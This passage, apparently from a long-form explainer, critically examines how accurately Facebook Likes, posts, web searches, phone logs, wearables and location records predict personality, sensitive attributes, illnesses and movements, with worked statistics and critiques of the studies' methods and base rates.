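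The researchers first built a table with a row for each person and a column for each page, entering 1 if the person had liked the page and 0 if not. They removed pages with fewer than 20 Likes and people with fewer than two, which left 55,814 pages. The table had more than three billion cells but only about 10 million Likes, so 99.7% of the cells were zeros.

A formula with a separate weight for every page would overfit badly, because there were almost as many pages as people. So the researchers shrank the table with singular value decomposition, a method that finds patterns in the pages that the same people tend to like. Each pattern is called a component, and each person gets a score on every component. Here is the method applied to five invented people and four pages.

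| | Camping | Hiking | Opera | Ballet | Component 1 | Component 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carl | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.40 | 0 |
| Dina | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.40 | 0 |
| Emil | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.79 | 0 |
| Fay | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.38 |
| Gus | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.85 |

The first component gives camping a weight of 0.79, hiking 0.62 and the other pages zero. A person's score is the sum of the weights of the pages they liked. The calculation groups camping with hiking only because the same people liked both, and a human reader has to add the label "outdoors".

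These weights let two scores per person reproduce the original table as closely as possible. Multiplying Emil's score by the weight for hiking gives about 0.49, so the shrunken table shows some interest in hiking even though he never liked that page. This is useful in real data, where two people with similar tastes may have no Likes in common.

The two components keep about 90% of the variation in the toy table. For most attributes, Kosinski and his colleagues used 100 components, which kept only 28% of the variation in the real table, so their predictions left out most of the detail in people's tastes.

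The last step was regression, which finds the weighting of the component scores that best matches the ground truth. In the toy example it might produce

openness = 3 + 0.1 × component 1 + 0.5 × component 2.

Fay's predicted score would be 3.69 and Emil's 3.08. For attributes with two categories, such as sex, a similar formula gives a probability. To test the method on new people, the researchers divided the volunteers into ten groups and predicted the attributes of each group with a formula fitted to the other nine.

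### What the Likes revealed

The study measured the Big Five, psychology's standard set of personality traits. These are openness (curiosity and a taste for new ideas), conscientiousness (being organised and reliable), extraversion, agreeableness (being cooperative and trusting) and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and low mood).

The researchers reported AUCs for some attributes and correlations for others. To put them on one scale, the table converts each correlation into the AUC for telling a person who scores in the upper half on the attribute from one in the lower half. For normally distributed scores, that AUC is 1/2 + (2/π)·arcsin(*r*/√2).

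| Attribute | Correlation | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| African American or white | | 0.95 |
| Sex | | 0.93 |
| Gay or straight (men) | | 0.88 |
| Democrat or Republican | | 0.85 |
| Christian or Muslim | | 0.82 |
| Gay or straight (women) | | 0.75 |
| Relationship status; use of tobacco, alcohol or drugs | | 0.65–0.73 |
| Parents together until the person was 21 | | 0.60 |
| Openness | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Extraversion | 0.40 | 0.68 |
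| Intelligence | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Satisfaction with life | 0.17 | 0.58 |

On this scale, extraversion was about as easy to predict from Likes as whether someone smoked or was single, and much harder to predict than sex or ethnicity.

The 88% figure for sexual orientation is the chance that the formula scored a randomly chosen gay man higher than a randomly chosen straight man, not the share of gay men it correctly identified. Only 4.3% of the men in the sample were gay. Suppose a company applied the formula to 10,000 men with the same proportion of gay men, and chose a cut-off that wrongly flagged 10% of the straight ones. If scores were normally distributed, it would flag about 279 of the 430 gay men and 957 straight men, so 77% of its flags would be wrong. Kosinski and his colleagues warned that such predictions could endanger someone's freedom or life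 even when they were incorrect.

Some of the most informative pages had an obvious connection to the attribute, but others did not. Liking curly fries, for example, was among the best predictors of high intelligence. Fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked explicitly gay pages, so most of the evidence of their sexual orientation came from widely liked pages, such as Britney Spears's, that were only slightly more popular with them than with other users.

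Predictions from a few Likes were better than chance, and each additional Like improved them less. For openness, most of the accuracy came from one broad pattern of taste, the third component, which raised the correlation from 0.1 to 0.4.

### Why groups are easier to predict than traits

Part of the difference comes from the ground truth. People nearly always report their sex correctly, but a short questionnaire can only estimate how extraverted they are.

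Many pages are also aimed at particular groups. The best predictors of being a woman included the pages for the cosmetics brand CoverGirl and a women's razor, and one of the best predictors of being Muslim was a page called "I'm A Muslim & I'm Proud". No pages are aimed at extraverts in the same way. The best predictors of extraversion included pages about beer pong, dancing and cheerleading. Some introverts enjoy these activities too, and most extraverts never liked the pages on Facebook.

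Traits such as extraversion also vary continuously, and most people are near the middle. If you pair people from the upper half with people from the lower half, many pairs will be almost identical in that trait. The groups in the study were further apart, partly because the researchers left out people in between. They compared Democrats with Republicans, ignoring everyone who had written something else, and people interested only in their own sex with people interested only in the opposite sex.

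The people in these groups had also chosen to declare their politics, religion or sexual orientation on their profiles, and people who do that may be more likely to like pages about it too. The researchers acknowledged that their results for these groups could therefore look better than they would for people who keep such things private.

### Computers against friends and spouses

In 2015 Wu Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell published a study that led to many headlines about computers knowing people better than their spouses do. They used 86,220 myPersonality volunteers who had answered a 100-question questionnaire. Facebook friends of some of the volunteers had described them on a ten-question version. The researchers checked how closely the friends' descriptions, and predictions from Likes, matched the volunteers' own answers.

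For a person with 227 Likes, the average at the time, the computer's predictions correlated with the person's own answers at 0.56, compared with 0.49 for friends' descriptions. The figures for spouses, relatives and colleagues came from an earlier meta-analysis, which pooled the results of studies of other people. By this comparison, the computer needed 10 Likes to beat a work colleague, 70 to beat a friend or flatmate, 150 to beat a family member and 300 to beat a spouse. Spouses scored 0.58, slightly higher than the computer with an average number of Likes.

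The researchers had adjusted these correlations upwards to allow for error in the questionnaires. *Digital Phenotyping of Big Five Personality Traits via Facebook Data Mining* (Marengo and Montag, 2020) lists lower figures for the same study, averaging 0.43 across the five traits. The adjustment probably explains some of the gap, and the number of Likes per person may explain the rest.

The computer had an important advantage over the friends because the researchers had fitted its formula to thousands of completed questionnaires to reproduce people's answers. The friends had no such training and had to turn their impressions of one person, formed in ordinary life, into ratings.

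A more basic dispute is whether a person's own answers are the right standard. Kyllonen and Kell (2018), in *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability*, argue that personality questionnaires really measure people's ideas about themselves. A man who wrongly thinks he is easy to get along with will say so on the questionnaire. If his answer is the standard, a formula that predicts it will count as a better judge of him than his wife, who knows he is wrong.

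Youyou and her colleagues partly addressed this by testing whether the computer's judgements or the friends' better predicted other things, such as substance use and political attitudes. The computer's usually did. But this test also favoured Likes, because liking a page about vodka reveals something about a person's drinking as well as their personality.

However, a 2024 synthesis of research on both kinds of judge found higher correlations for humans. Across 30 samples, human judgements correlated with people's own answers at between 0.38 for neuroticism and 0.57 for openness. Computer predictions averaged 0.30 across 42 studies. The studies involved different people and methods, so they do not prove that humans are better, but they suggest that the computer's win in 2015 depended on having plenty of Likes and a very large sample to learn from.

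### What the pooled studies show

Azucar, Marengo and Settanni (2018), in *Predicting the Big 5 personality traits from digital footprints on social media*, pooled studies of several platforms and found correlations from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion. Marengo and Montag later pooled 23 studies of Facebook alone. The table compares both analyses with the two studies of Likes. Its figures for Azucar and colleagues come from Panfilova and Turdakov (2024), *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits*.

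| Trait | Kosinski and colleagues, 2013 | Youyou and colleagues, 2015 | Azucar and colleagues, pooled | Marengo and Montag, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Extraversion | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Agreeableness | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Neuroticism | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Marengo and Montag found an overall average correlation of 0.34. A predictor that accurate ranks about 61 in 100 random pairs of people correctly. They concluded that such predictions could be useful for describing groups but not for assessing individuals.

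The studies are not independent, so the agreement between the columns is weaker evidence than it seems. Of the 23 studies that Marengo and Montag pooled, 17 used data from myPersonality, which means that different teams had mostly tried different methods on the same pool of volunteers.

Both meta-analyses also found that predictions improved when researchers added demographic facts such as age and sex. Marengo and Montag estimated a very large gain, 0.24, but the studies they list give reason to doubt it. Only five included demographics. Three of them had small samples, of 167 to 537 people, and reported correlations from 0.48 to 0.77. Two of those three had not tested their formulas on new people, so overfitting may have inflated their results. The largest of the five, with 3,731 people, tested its formula on new people and found correlations of only 0.16 to 0.27.

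### Phones and old Likes

Stachl and colleagues tested whether personality could be predicted from volunteers' smartphone logs rather than Facebook data. They measured communication, music listening, app use, movement, overall phone activity, and activity by day and night, but not what people wrote or said. These measures predicted extraversion, openness and conscientiousness moderately well, but only some aspects of neuroticism, and agreeableness hardly at all.

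Extraverts call and message more people, and a phone records this directly. The log shows much less about whether someone is kind during those calls. Marengo (2023), in *Predicting Big Five personality traits from smartphone data*, pooled studies and found small to moderate associations overall between phone data and personality. Call and text logs predicted extraversion better than other phone data did, and combining several kinds of data improved predictions for every trait except neuroticism.

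Traces can also stay informative for years. *Examining the Postdictive Validity of Self-Report Big Five Personality Traits* (Marengo and Settanni, 2024) compared 601 Italian Facebook users' answers to a short personality questionnaire with ten years of their earlier Likes. The participants had liked 434,252 different pages, which the researchers sorted into 20 topics using Facebook's page categories.

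The average correlations were weak. None was larger than about 0.15, and none reached 0.10 for agreeableness or neuroticism. Extraverts liked more pages about nightclubs (an average correlation of 0.12) and restaurants (0.10), and open people liked more pages about the arts (0.10 to 0.11). Most of the correlations changed little from year to year, though several for openness were stronger with recent Likes than with old ones.

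Each of these figures describes a single topic, so they are consistent with the correlations of 0.3 to 0.4 in other studies. A formula that combines many weak clues can predict considerably more accurately than any one of them alone.

Conscientious people liked fewer pages about music, video games, art and almost everything else. They also liked fewer pages in total, and that correlation (−0.15) is as strong as the correlation for any single topic. Because the researchers counted Likes in each topic instead of measuring each topic's share of the total, some of the topic differences may reflect how often conscientious people clicked the button rather than their tastes.

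### How much questionnaire error matters

People give somewhat different answers when they take the same questionnaire twice, and no method can predict the random part of those differences. If the two sets of scores correlate at *R*, even a perfect measure of the underlying trait would correlate with one set at only √*R*. For a good questionnaire with *R* = 0.8, the highest possible correlation is about 0.89.

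Dividing an observed correlation by the ceiling estimates what the correlation would be without questionnaire error. A correlation of 0.40 becomes 0.45, so this error explains little of the gap between current predictors and perfect ones.

Measurement error matters more when the questionnaire is unreliable. Kosinski and his colleagues noted that their short openness scale had a retest correlation of only 0.50, close to the 0.43 they obtained from Likes, and concluded that Likes were roughly as informative about openness as the test itself. That is fair for this test, but partly because the test was weak. The ceiling for the correlation was √0.50, or 0.71, well above the 0.43 from Likes. In the 2015 study, which used a questionnaire five times as long, the correlations were higher for all five traits. Better measurement may be one reason, although the volunteers and their Likes also differed.

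The ceiling helps identify results that are too good to be true. Panfilova and Turdakov cite a program that reportedly identified the five traits with 89% to 94% accuracy. When *R* is 0.8, even perfect knowledge of a trait would predict whether someone scores above or below the middle with only 85% accuracy. A higher figure suggests uneven groups, where always guessing the larger one scores well, or a mistake such as testing the program on people it was trained on.

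Some questionnaire errors are systematic because people tend to judge themselves against those around them. A fairly outgoing person with very outgoing friends, for example, may report being quiet. *Couples, Friends Show Similarity in Personality Traits After All*, from the Association for Psychological Science, explains that this can hide similarities between friends. When researchers instead inferred personality from the Likes and posts of 295,320 people, friends and couples did look similar. Traces may therefore capture something self-ratings miss. But friends also introduce each other to bands and share jokes, so their Likes could match even if their personalities did not.

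When a personality questionnaire and a prediction from behavioural traces disagree, it is often impossible to tell which is wrong. In *Authentic self-expression on social media is associated with greater subjective well-being*, Bailey, Matz and colleagues (2020) compared the two for 10,560 Facebook users and treated any gap as a sign that the person was presenting an idealised self online. People with smaller gaps were slightly more satisfied with their lives. But these predictions are inaccurate enough that much of the gap must be prediction error.

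### Volunteers, demographics and access

The myPersonality volunteers chose to take psychological tests on Facebook. Their average age was under 26, and 62% were women. The Italian study first recruited ten university students, who passed the invitation on, and 74% of the final sample were women. A formula could do better or worse on the general public. A wider range of ages and backgrounds could make people easier to tell apart, but many people outside these samples leave few Likes or none.

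*Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019) used a better sample of 2,623 Americans, who were representative of the country in income. Likes and status updates predicted income with a correlation of up to 0.43, as high as the best result for personality in 2013. These methods therefore also work on people who don't seek out personality tests.

In the same study, adding likes and updates to demographic facts explained 6 to 16 percentage points more of the variance in income, and the combination reached a correlation with income of up to 0.49. An advertiser that already knows someone's age, sex and education gains only those 6 to 16 points from likes and updates.

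For some traits, traces may add little to what demographics already predict. Suppose women score 0.4 standard deviations higher than men on neuroticism. Likes reveal sex very well, so a formula that used them only to distinguish women from men would achieve a correlation of about 0.2 with neuroticism. If the full formula reached 0.3, sex alone could account for over 40% of the variance it explained. But demographics probably don't account for all of the predictive power. When Marengo and Settanni adjusted for sex, age and education, the links between traits and topics barely changed.

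Likes are also much harder to obtain than they were in 2013, when they were public by default. In 2018 it emerged that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz. Facebook then restricted what apps could collect and banned myPersonality the same year. Marengo and Settanni, who gathered their data that spring, needed Facebook's approval for their app and each participant's permission. In 2021 Facebook began replacing Likes on public pages with a button for following them.

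A formula fitted to Facebook pages from 2012 would not be much use today, since many of those pages have been forgotten. Repeating the method would require new records from many thousands of people, along with their questionnaire answers. Facebook has the records, and it also has the ground truth for attributes that users state on their profiles, such as age and sex.

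## How well traces reveal health

Health is a better test than personality of what traces reveal, because inferences can be checked against a doctor's diagnosis instead of a questionnaire. Few studies use a diagnosis, though. Downing, Tramontozzi and colleagues screened 2,499 papers on search histories and illness for *Harnessing Internet Search Data as a Potential Tool for Medical Diagnosis* (2025). They discarded 1,361 because nobody had confirmed the diagnosis with the patient or from a separate source, and only 40 met all their criteria.

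### Facebook posts and medical records

*Facebook language predicts depression in medical records* (Eichstaedt, Smith and colleagues, 2018) studied 683 patients at a city emergency department who agreed to share their Facebook posts and medical records. Of these, 114 had a diagnosis of depression. The researchers compared each of them with five patients who had no such diagnosis, using only what all six had posted before the diagnosis first appeared in the depressed patient's records.

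The researchers counted how often each patient used different words, phrases and topics (groups of words that tend to occur together). A formula based mainly on these counts had an AUC of 0.69, which means that, given a depressed and a non-depressed patient, it scored the depressed patient higher about 69% of the time. The AUC was 0.57 for demographics alone and 0.54 for posting times.

Patients who were later diagnosed wrote more about tears, pain and loneliness, and used "I" and "me" more. They also wrote more about hospitals and surgery, which is not necessarily a sign of low mood. People who often see doctors have more opportunities to be diagnosed, so the formula may have partly detected contact with doctors.

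For the 307 patients with enough posts to test how far ahead the formula worked, it had an AUC of 0.72 on posts from the six months before diagnosis, but only 0.62 on posts from three to nine months before. Doctors often record depression long after it begins, so even the earlier posts may have come from people who were already ill.

Eichstaedt and colleagues concluded that the formula was about as accurate as the questionnaires doctors use to screen for depression. The figures for the questionnaires came from a different study, which compared the answers of 1,551 elderly people with their insurance records. The comparison shows that posts and questionnaires agree about equally well with medical records, but they may not be equally good at detecting depression, because such records miss many depressed people. If doctors have recorded only half of the depressed people in a group, a perfect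 questionnaire will flag twice as many people as the records list, and half of its flags will count as errors.

*Evaluating the predictability of medical conditions from social media posts* (Merchant, Asch and colleagues, 2019) extended the approach to 21 groups of conditions in 999 patients, who had written about 20 million words on Facebook. Their posts predicted all 21 better than chance. Adding posts to age, sex and race improved the prediction for 18 of them. The table shows the conditions with the largest improvements.

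| Condition | Patients with it | AUC from posts |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy (women only) | 323 | 0.79 |
| Diabetes | 49 | 0.74 |
| Anxiety | 122 | 0.66 |
| Depression | 149 | 0.64 |
| Psychoses | 73 | 0.58 |

Body-mass index, a risk factor doctors routinely measure, predicted diabetes in the same patients with an AUC of 0.64, so it did worse than their posts. But Merchant and colleagues used people's whole posting histories, including what they wrote after a diagnosis. The formula could easily have identified a pregnancy that a woman had already announced on Facebook.

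The result for diabetes also depends on few patients. Patients who mentioned God, family and prayer most were 15 times as likely to have diabetes as those who mentioned them least, but the margin of error ran from about 3 times to infinity. Merchant and colleagues warn that the link may be specific to their patients, of whom 71% were Black, 76% were women and 70% were 30 or younger.

Posts can look more revealing when the comparison group is healthier. *Identifying signals associated with psychiatric illness* reports that Facebook activity distinguished people with schizophrenia-spectrum or mood disorders from healthy volunteers more than a year before their first psychiatric hospitalisation. Doctors had confirmed the diagnoses. Distinguishing patients from healthy volunteers is easier than distinguishing them from other hospital patients, which may help explain why Merchant and colleagues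 got only 0.58 for psychoses.

### Labels that people give themselves

Medical records are hard to obtain, so many researchers instead look for people who announce an illness online. *Emotion Granularity from Text* (2024) describes a team that searched Twitter for phrases such as "diagnosed with" plus the name of a condition. The team removed false hits, such as tweets about a relative's diagnosis. A clinical psychologist checked a sample of 500 tweets and judged that 99.2% did announce a diagnosis, but this check couldn't confirm that the writers had the illness.

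Such labels can be unreliable. According to *Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research* (2025), people's reports of a past depression diagnosis agree only modestly with structured clinical interviews. The label can also go out of date. *Then and Now* (2022) examines whether the 2018 posts of someone who announced a diagnosis in 2015 still represent depression.

Although errors of this kind normally make a predictor look worse, self-declared labels can make it look better, because they come from the same posts as the data. Suppose that 60% of people who have announced a depression diagnosis also post about therapy or medication, compared with 5% of other users. A program that flags everyone who posts about treatment will have a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95%. But because the program recognises people who talk openly about mental health, it will miss 90% of depressed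 people who keep their illness private if only 10% of them post about treatment.

In *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019) built predictors using three common substitutes for a diagnosis. The predictors did well on other people labelled the same way but poorly on actual mental health patients. In *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?*, Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020) also found that predictors lost substantial accuracy when moved from one social media platform to another.

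More recently, *The Topology of Recovery* (2026) had the same difficulty. It classed people in online communities as improving if phrases such as "therapy is helping" appeared in their latest posts but not their earliest ones. Two researchers agreed closely on the phrases (a kappa of 0.89, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The resulting labels agreed only moderately with human judges (0.52) and with changes in how people posted (0.41), so close agreement on the phrases did not ensure that the labels measured recovery very well.

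A high test score can also hide basic mistakes. *Population-Level Profiling of DSM-5 Depressive Symptom Language Among Twitter Users* (2026) describes a program trained only on sentences about symptoms. It scored about 0.9 out of 1 on similar sentences, but when the researchers ran it on ordinary tweets, it confidently labelled sports banter as symptoms of depression.

Questionnaires avoid part of the problem because people's answers are separate from their posts. When Eichstaedt and colleagues used equal numbers of depressed and non-depressed patients, their formula was about as accurate as those in two earlier Twitter studies that had used questionnaires. In *Head versus heart*, Facebook posts predicted depression with a correlation of 0.31, but age and gender alone reached 0.25. Adding posts to age and gender raised the correlation only to 0.32, which increased the share of variance explained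 from about 6% to 10%.

### Searches before a cancer diagnosis

People may tell a search engine about symptoms they would never mention on Facebook. In *Screening for Pancreatic Adenocarcinoma using Signals from Web Search Logs*, Paparrizos, White and Horvitz (2016) used Bing search logs to look for early signs of the most common type of pancreatic cancer, which doctors often find too late to treat effectively.

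The researchers had no medical records, so they looked for people who had made searches such as "just diagnosed with pancreatic cancer". They found 3,203 and kept the 1,072 who had earlier searched for at least one symptom. They compared this group with about three million people who had searched for similar symptoms but never for pancreatic cancer. They then tested whether a program could tell the two groups apart from searches made at least a week before the apparent diagnosis.

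The best clue to cancer was the number of different symptoms a person had searched for. The order of searches also mattered. A search for back pain was evidence against cancer, probably because back pain is common and has many causes, but a search for back pain followed by one for yellow skin or eyes was evidence for it.

The AUC was 0.90, much higher than for any condition in the Facebook studies. But warning millions of people about cancer would cause great alarm unless false positives were extremely rare, so the researchers focused on very strict cut-offs. The table gives the results for the whole sample, with counts calculated from the published rates.

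| Healthy people wrongly flagged | Cases found | False alarms | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 52 (5%) | 30 | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 89 (8%) | 303 | 23% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 185 (17%) | 3,025 | 6% |
| 1 in 100 | 391 (36%) | 30,250 | 1.3% |
| 1 in 10 | 772 (72%) | 302,505 | 0.3% |

At the strictest setting, most flags were correct, but the program missed 95% of the cases. The 52 it found were only 1.6% of the original 3,203, which included people who had not searched for symptoms beforehand. In a smaller group of 337 cases with longer search histories, the program found almost as many 21 weeks before the apparent diagnosis (22) as one week before (24).

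In *Can search engine data predict pancreatic cancer?*, the psychologist Gigerenzer objected that the low false-positive rates would mislead people. He assumed that 10 in 100,000 users had undetected pancreatic cancer. If the program found 10% of cases and wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 healthy people, about 10 of every 11 alarms would be false. The table's figures look better because cancer was more than three times as common in the researchers' sample. Gigerenzer also pointed out that earlier detection can raise five-year survival rates without saving anyone, because the five years start sooner.

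The labels are another weakness. Over 40% of the people labelled as patients searched for treatments soon afterwards, often using technical terms, which suggests that many did have a diagnosis or were close to someone who did. But the researchers had left out people who searched for pancreatic cancer without saying they had it. Many were presumably worried about symptoms, and they are the hardest to tell from real patients. When the researchers added them to the training data as healthy people, accuracy fell.

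Barcroft, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2024), in *Using online search activity for earlier detection of gynaecological malignancy*, used hospital diagnoses instead of these labels. They recruited women whose doctors had sent them to a London hospital with suspected cancer, and 235 of them provided usable Google search histories. Of these, 61 were diagnosed with cancer and 174 with something less serious. This comparison is harder than the one in the Bing study because all the women had been worried enough to see a doctor.

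Searches made at least 60 days before the referral gave an AUC of 0.74, and those made at least 360 days before gave 0.64. Barcroft and colleagues also report 0.82, which they compare with established screening for cervical cancer (0.87) and breast cancer (0.88). They reached that figure by dropping 82 women who had not searched for any health condition and adjusting the result upwards to allow for the smaller sample. They had also tried many time periods, so luck probably contributed to the best result.

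Adding the women's answers to a symptom questionnaire lowered the figure from 0.82 to 0.77. Extra information about symptoms should not make cancer harder to detect, so the drop suggests that the sample was too small for the program to learn reliably.

One version of the program detected 36% of the cancers while wrongly flagging 8% of the other women. In a group like this one, it would flag about 22 women correctly and 14 wrongly, which might help a doctor decide whom to see first. It would be useless for women in general, because these cancers are so much rarer among them that nearly every flag would be wrong.

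Shopping records carry a weaker signal. Barcroft and colleagues cite a study of loyalty-card purchases by 153 women with ovarian cancer. Up to 13 months before diagnosis, purchases of indigestion remedies distinguished these women from healthy women with an AUC of 0.65, and purchases of painkillers did so with an AUC of 0.63.

### Phones and fitness trackers

Posts and searches depend on what people choose to type, but a phone or fitness tracker records behaviour whether or not its owner mentions being ill. Researchers first have to turn the readings into numbers. For movement, they can count the places someone visits and use entropy to measure how evenly the person's time is divided between them. Someone who spends 12 hours at home, 8 at work and 4 at a friend's house has an entropy of about 1.5 bits for the day, compared with about 0.4 bits for someone who spends 22 hours at home and 2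 at a shop.

Researchers can summarise sleep data as the total time asleep or the number of times a person wakes. They can summarise typing as the pauses between keystrokes or the use of the delete key, without recording the words.

For *GLOBEM Dataset* (2022), Xu, Zhang and colleagues collected behavioural traces from 497 students at an American university over ten weeks each spring from 2018 to 2021. An app recorded location, calls, phone unlocks and nearby Bluetooth devices, and a Fitbit recorded steps and sleep. The students filled in short questionnaires about their mood. In every year, students who reported more symptoms tended to sleep less, unlock their phones more at night, move around less and stay at home more.

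These patterns suggest that a program could detect depression from the data. Xu and colleagues tested 18 methods, including nine from earlier research on detecting depression. Each method tried to identify students with at least mild symptoms, which appeared in 40% to 47% of the reports, depending on the questionnaire. The table shows the average of sensitivity and specificity for six of the methods, where 50% is no better than guessing.

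| What the method uses | Same students, later in the same year | A year not used in training | Same students in a different year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 53.6% | 49.8% | 49.6% |
| Location and screen use | 55.7% | 53.6% | 56.5% |
| Location and physical activity | 56.2% | 50.6% | 48.0% |
| Combinations of behaviours in context | 69.1% | 50.2% | 49.4% |
| Changes in each sensor's readings | 64.9% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
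| Patterns learned by reordering shuffled data | 62.6% | 54.7% | 57.3% |

The method that did best within a single year did no better than chance on data from a new year. This is probably because of the problem Saeb and colleagues described. In the first column, the program had been trained on earlier weeks of data from the same students, so it could do well by recognising them. People's routines are distinctive. In a separate test, a simple program given 50 days of each student's data identified the right student and year from 705 possibilities 46% of the time.

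The pandemic made the test harder, since students took about half as many steps in the last two years as in the first two. Mild symptoms on a short questionnaire are also hard to predict, and severe depression may change people's routines more. Since 2022, researchers at Apple and Google have trained models on wearable data from far more people, so these results don't measure what the best current systems can do. Even so, they show that a good result within one group of students is weak evidence of how well a method will work on the next group.

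### Depression in the posts of Black Americans

Predictors can also fail for one group while working reasonably well for another. In *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024) studied 868 American Facebook users, half Black and half White, with similar ages and the same balance of men and women. All had completed a standard depression questionnaire. They trained one program on each group's posts and tested both programs on both groups. The programs' predictions had the following correlations with the questionnaire.

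| | Tested on White participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on White participants | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Trained on Black participants | 0.20 | 0.13 |

With a correlation of 0.39, a program ranks about 63 in 100 random pairs correctly; with 0.13, it ranks about 54 correctly. Training on Black participants made no difference, which suggests that the problem is not only that programs usually learn from White people's posts. Frequent use of "I", the best-known sign of depression in writing, rose with depression only among White participants. A single accuracy figure for the whole sample would have hidden these differences between Black and White participants.

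Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in Black people's language, or may show in ways they did not measure, such as tone of voice. De Freitas (2024), in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, thinks a better explanation is that Facebook posts are public, and people who face both racism and the stigma of mental illness may save depressive feelings for private conversations. He adds that newer language models, trained on far more text, might detect signs that the older programs missed.

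De Freitas offers no new data, but Merchant and colleagues' hospital study gives his argument some support. Most of the patients were Black, and posts from the sample as a whole still predicted depression with an AUC of 0.64. But the researchers did not report results by race, so the White patients could account for much of that accuracy.

### Which conditions leave strong traces

Pregnancy leaves one of the strongest traces, because people talk about it and it changes what they do for months. Diabetes may leave a strong trace too, but the evidence comes from 49 patients at one hospital. Researchers have studied depression far more. It leaves a moderate trace in what people write, at least among White Americans, and a faint one in how students move and sleep. General health is hard to infer from posts. *Estimating the Health-Related Quality of Life of Twitter Users Using Semantic Processing*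 reports an AUC of only 0.64 for distinguishing people with good quality of life from those with poor quality of life.

Cancer leaves little trace in a person's browsing history until it causes symptoms and the person looks them up. Some of the cancer patients interviewed for *Acceptability of Sharing Internet Browsing History for Cancer Research* said they had mostly gone online for health information after their diagnosis, too late for those searches to give an early warning.

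The most revealing traces require almost no inference. The 3,203 people in the Bing study had typed into the search engine that they had pancreatic cancer, and the volunteer with the irregular heartbeat had phoned a hotline for a heart-monitoring device. A company with access to these records could advertise to these people without a statistical formula. It would know much less about someone who was ill but had never searched, written or called about it.

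## How well traces reveal intentions and later life events

A search about an illness reveals something about a person's present, but advertisers and insurers often want to know about the future. "Predicting behaviour" can mean predicting a person's next action, such as where Anna will go in the next hour. It can also mean detecting a plan she has already made, such as buying a kayak this month, or forecasting an outcome years away, such as whether she will lose her job before she is 50.

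Traces usually predict a person's next action best, their plans less well and distant outcomes least well. People repeat most of what they do, so the next action often resembles earlier ones. People leave traces when they prepare to carry out a plan, but they also hide, change and drop plans. Distant outcomes depend partly on events that have not happened yet.

### Where a person will be next

The best-known figure on this subject, 93%, comes from *Limits of Predictability* (Song et al., 2010), which studied three months of phone records from 50,000 people. Whenever someone used their phone, the record showed the nearest mast, which placed them within an area of about 3 square kilometres. A news story carried by KDnuggets, *Study Makes It Official* (2010), reported that one of the researchers could predict anyone's location at any time with 93% accuracy.

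The 93% is an upper limit on how well any program could predict people's locations. Song et al. calculated it from how repetitive people's movements were, without making any actual predictions. If a typical person had moved at random among the places they visited, the uncertainty about their location each hour would have been about 6 bits, equivalent to 2⁶ = 64 equally likely places. Accounting for how often people visited each place, and in what order, reduced the uncertainty to about 0.8 bits, or 2^0.8 = 1.74 places.

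The highest possible success rate, Π, then follows from

*S* = *H*(Π) + (1 − Π) × log₂(*N* − 1),

where *S* is the uncertainty in bits and *N* is the number of places. *H*(Π) is the uncertainty about whether a guess will be right, and the last term is the uncertainty about where the person is when the guess is wrong. With 64 places and Π = 0.93, the two terms are 0.37 and 0.42. They add up to 0.79, close to the measured 0.8. The 53% limit on guessing a Twitter user's next word came from the same kind of calculation.

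Song et al. also tried a simple rule: guess the place where the person had most often been at that hour of the week. The guess was right about 70% of the time overall and about 90% of the time at night. It did worst around lunchtime and in the early evening, when people were on the move. The researchers picked each person's usual places from the same records they used to check the rule, so a real forecast would probably do slightly worse.

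A program may do well on this task using little more than a person's home and work locations, because people spent about 60% of their time in their two most visited places.

The limit also depends heavily on the kind of record. *Contrasting social and non-social sources of predictability in human mobility* (2021) reports a typical limit of only about 40% for users of Gowalla, an app where people announced their location. Some users visited many places, and 23 never went to the same place twice. Phone company records include many hours at home, while users of such an app choose which visits to announce.

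### Why first visits and purchases are harder

Cuttone, Lehmann and González (2016), in *Understanding Predictability and Exploration in Human Mobility*, showed that the answer depends heavily on how the question is worded. They followed 454 Danish students for between three months and a year, recording their locations every 15 minutes, usually to within about 20 metres. The table gives typical results for two questions they asked about the same data.

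| Question | Simple rule | Best program tested | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where will the student be in 15 minutes? | "Where they are now": about 70% | About 70% | About 95% |
| Where will the student go next? | "Their most visited place": about 30% | Under 45% | About 68% |

When the test included periods when students stayed in one place, a program that had learned each student's past movements did no better than assuming that the student would stay put. Accuracy dropped sharply when those periods were left out.

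First visits are a large part of why the students' next stops are hard to predict. Between 20% and 25% of their stops were at places that hadn't appeared earlier in their records, and a program that chooses only among known places gets all of these wrong. The students kept finding about four new places a week, and they visited 70% of all their places only once.

Cuttone and colleagues also tried the easier task of predicting whether the next stop would be somewhere new, without naming the place. Their program caught 65% of first visits, but only 30% of the stops it flagged were new places, not much better than flagging at random. Students have irregular timetables, so office workers might be easier to predict.

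Predictable moments are often the least useful to an advertiser. It is easy to predict that Anna will be at home at three in the morning, but a kayak shop would rather know when she will first visit a boat dealer.

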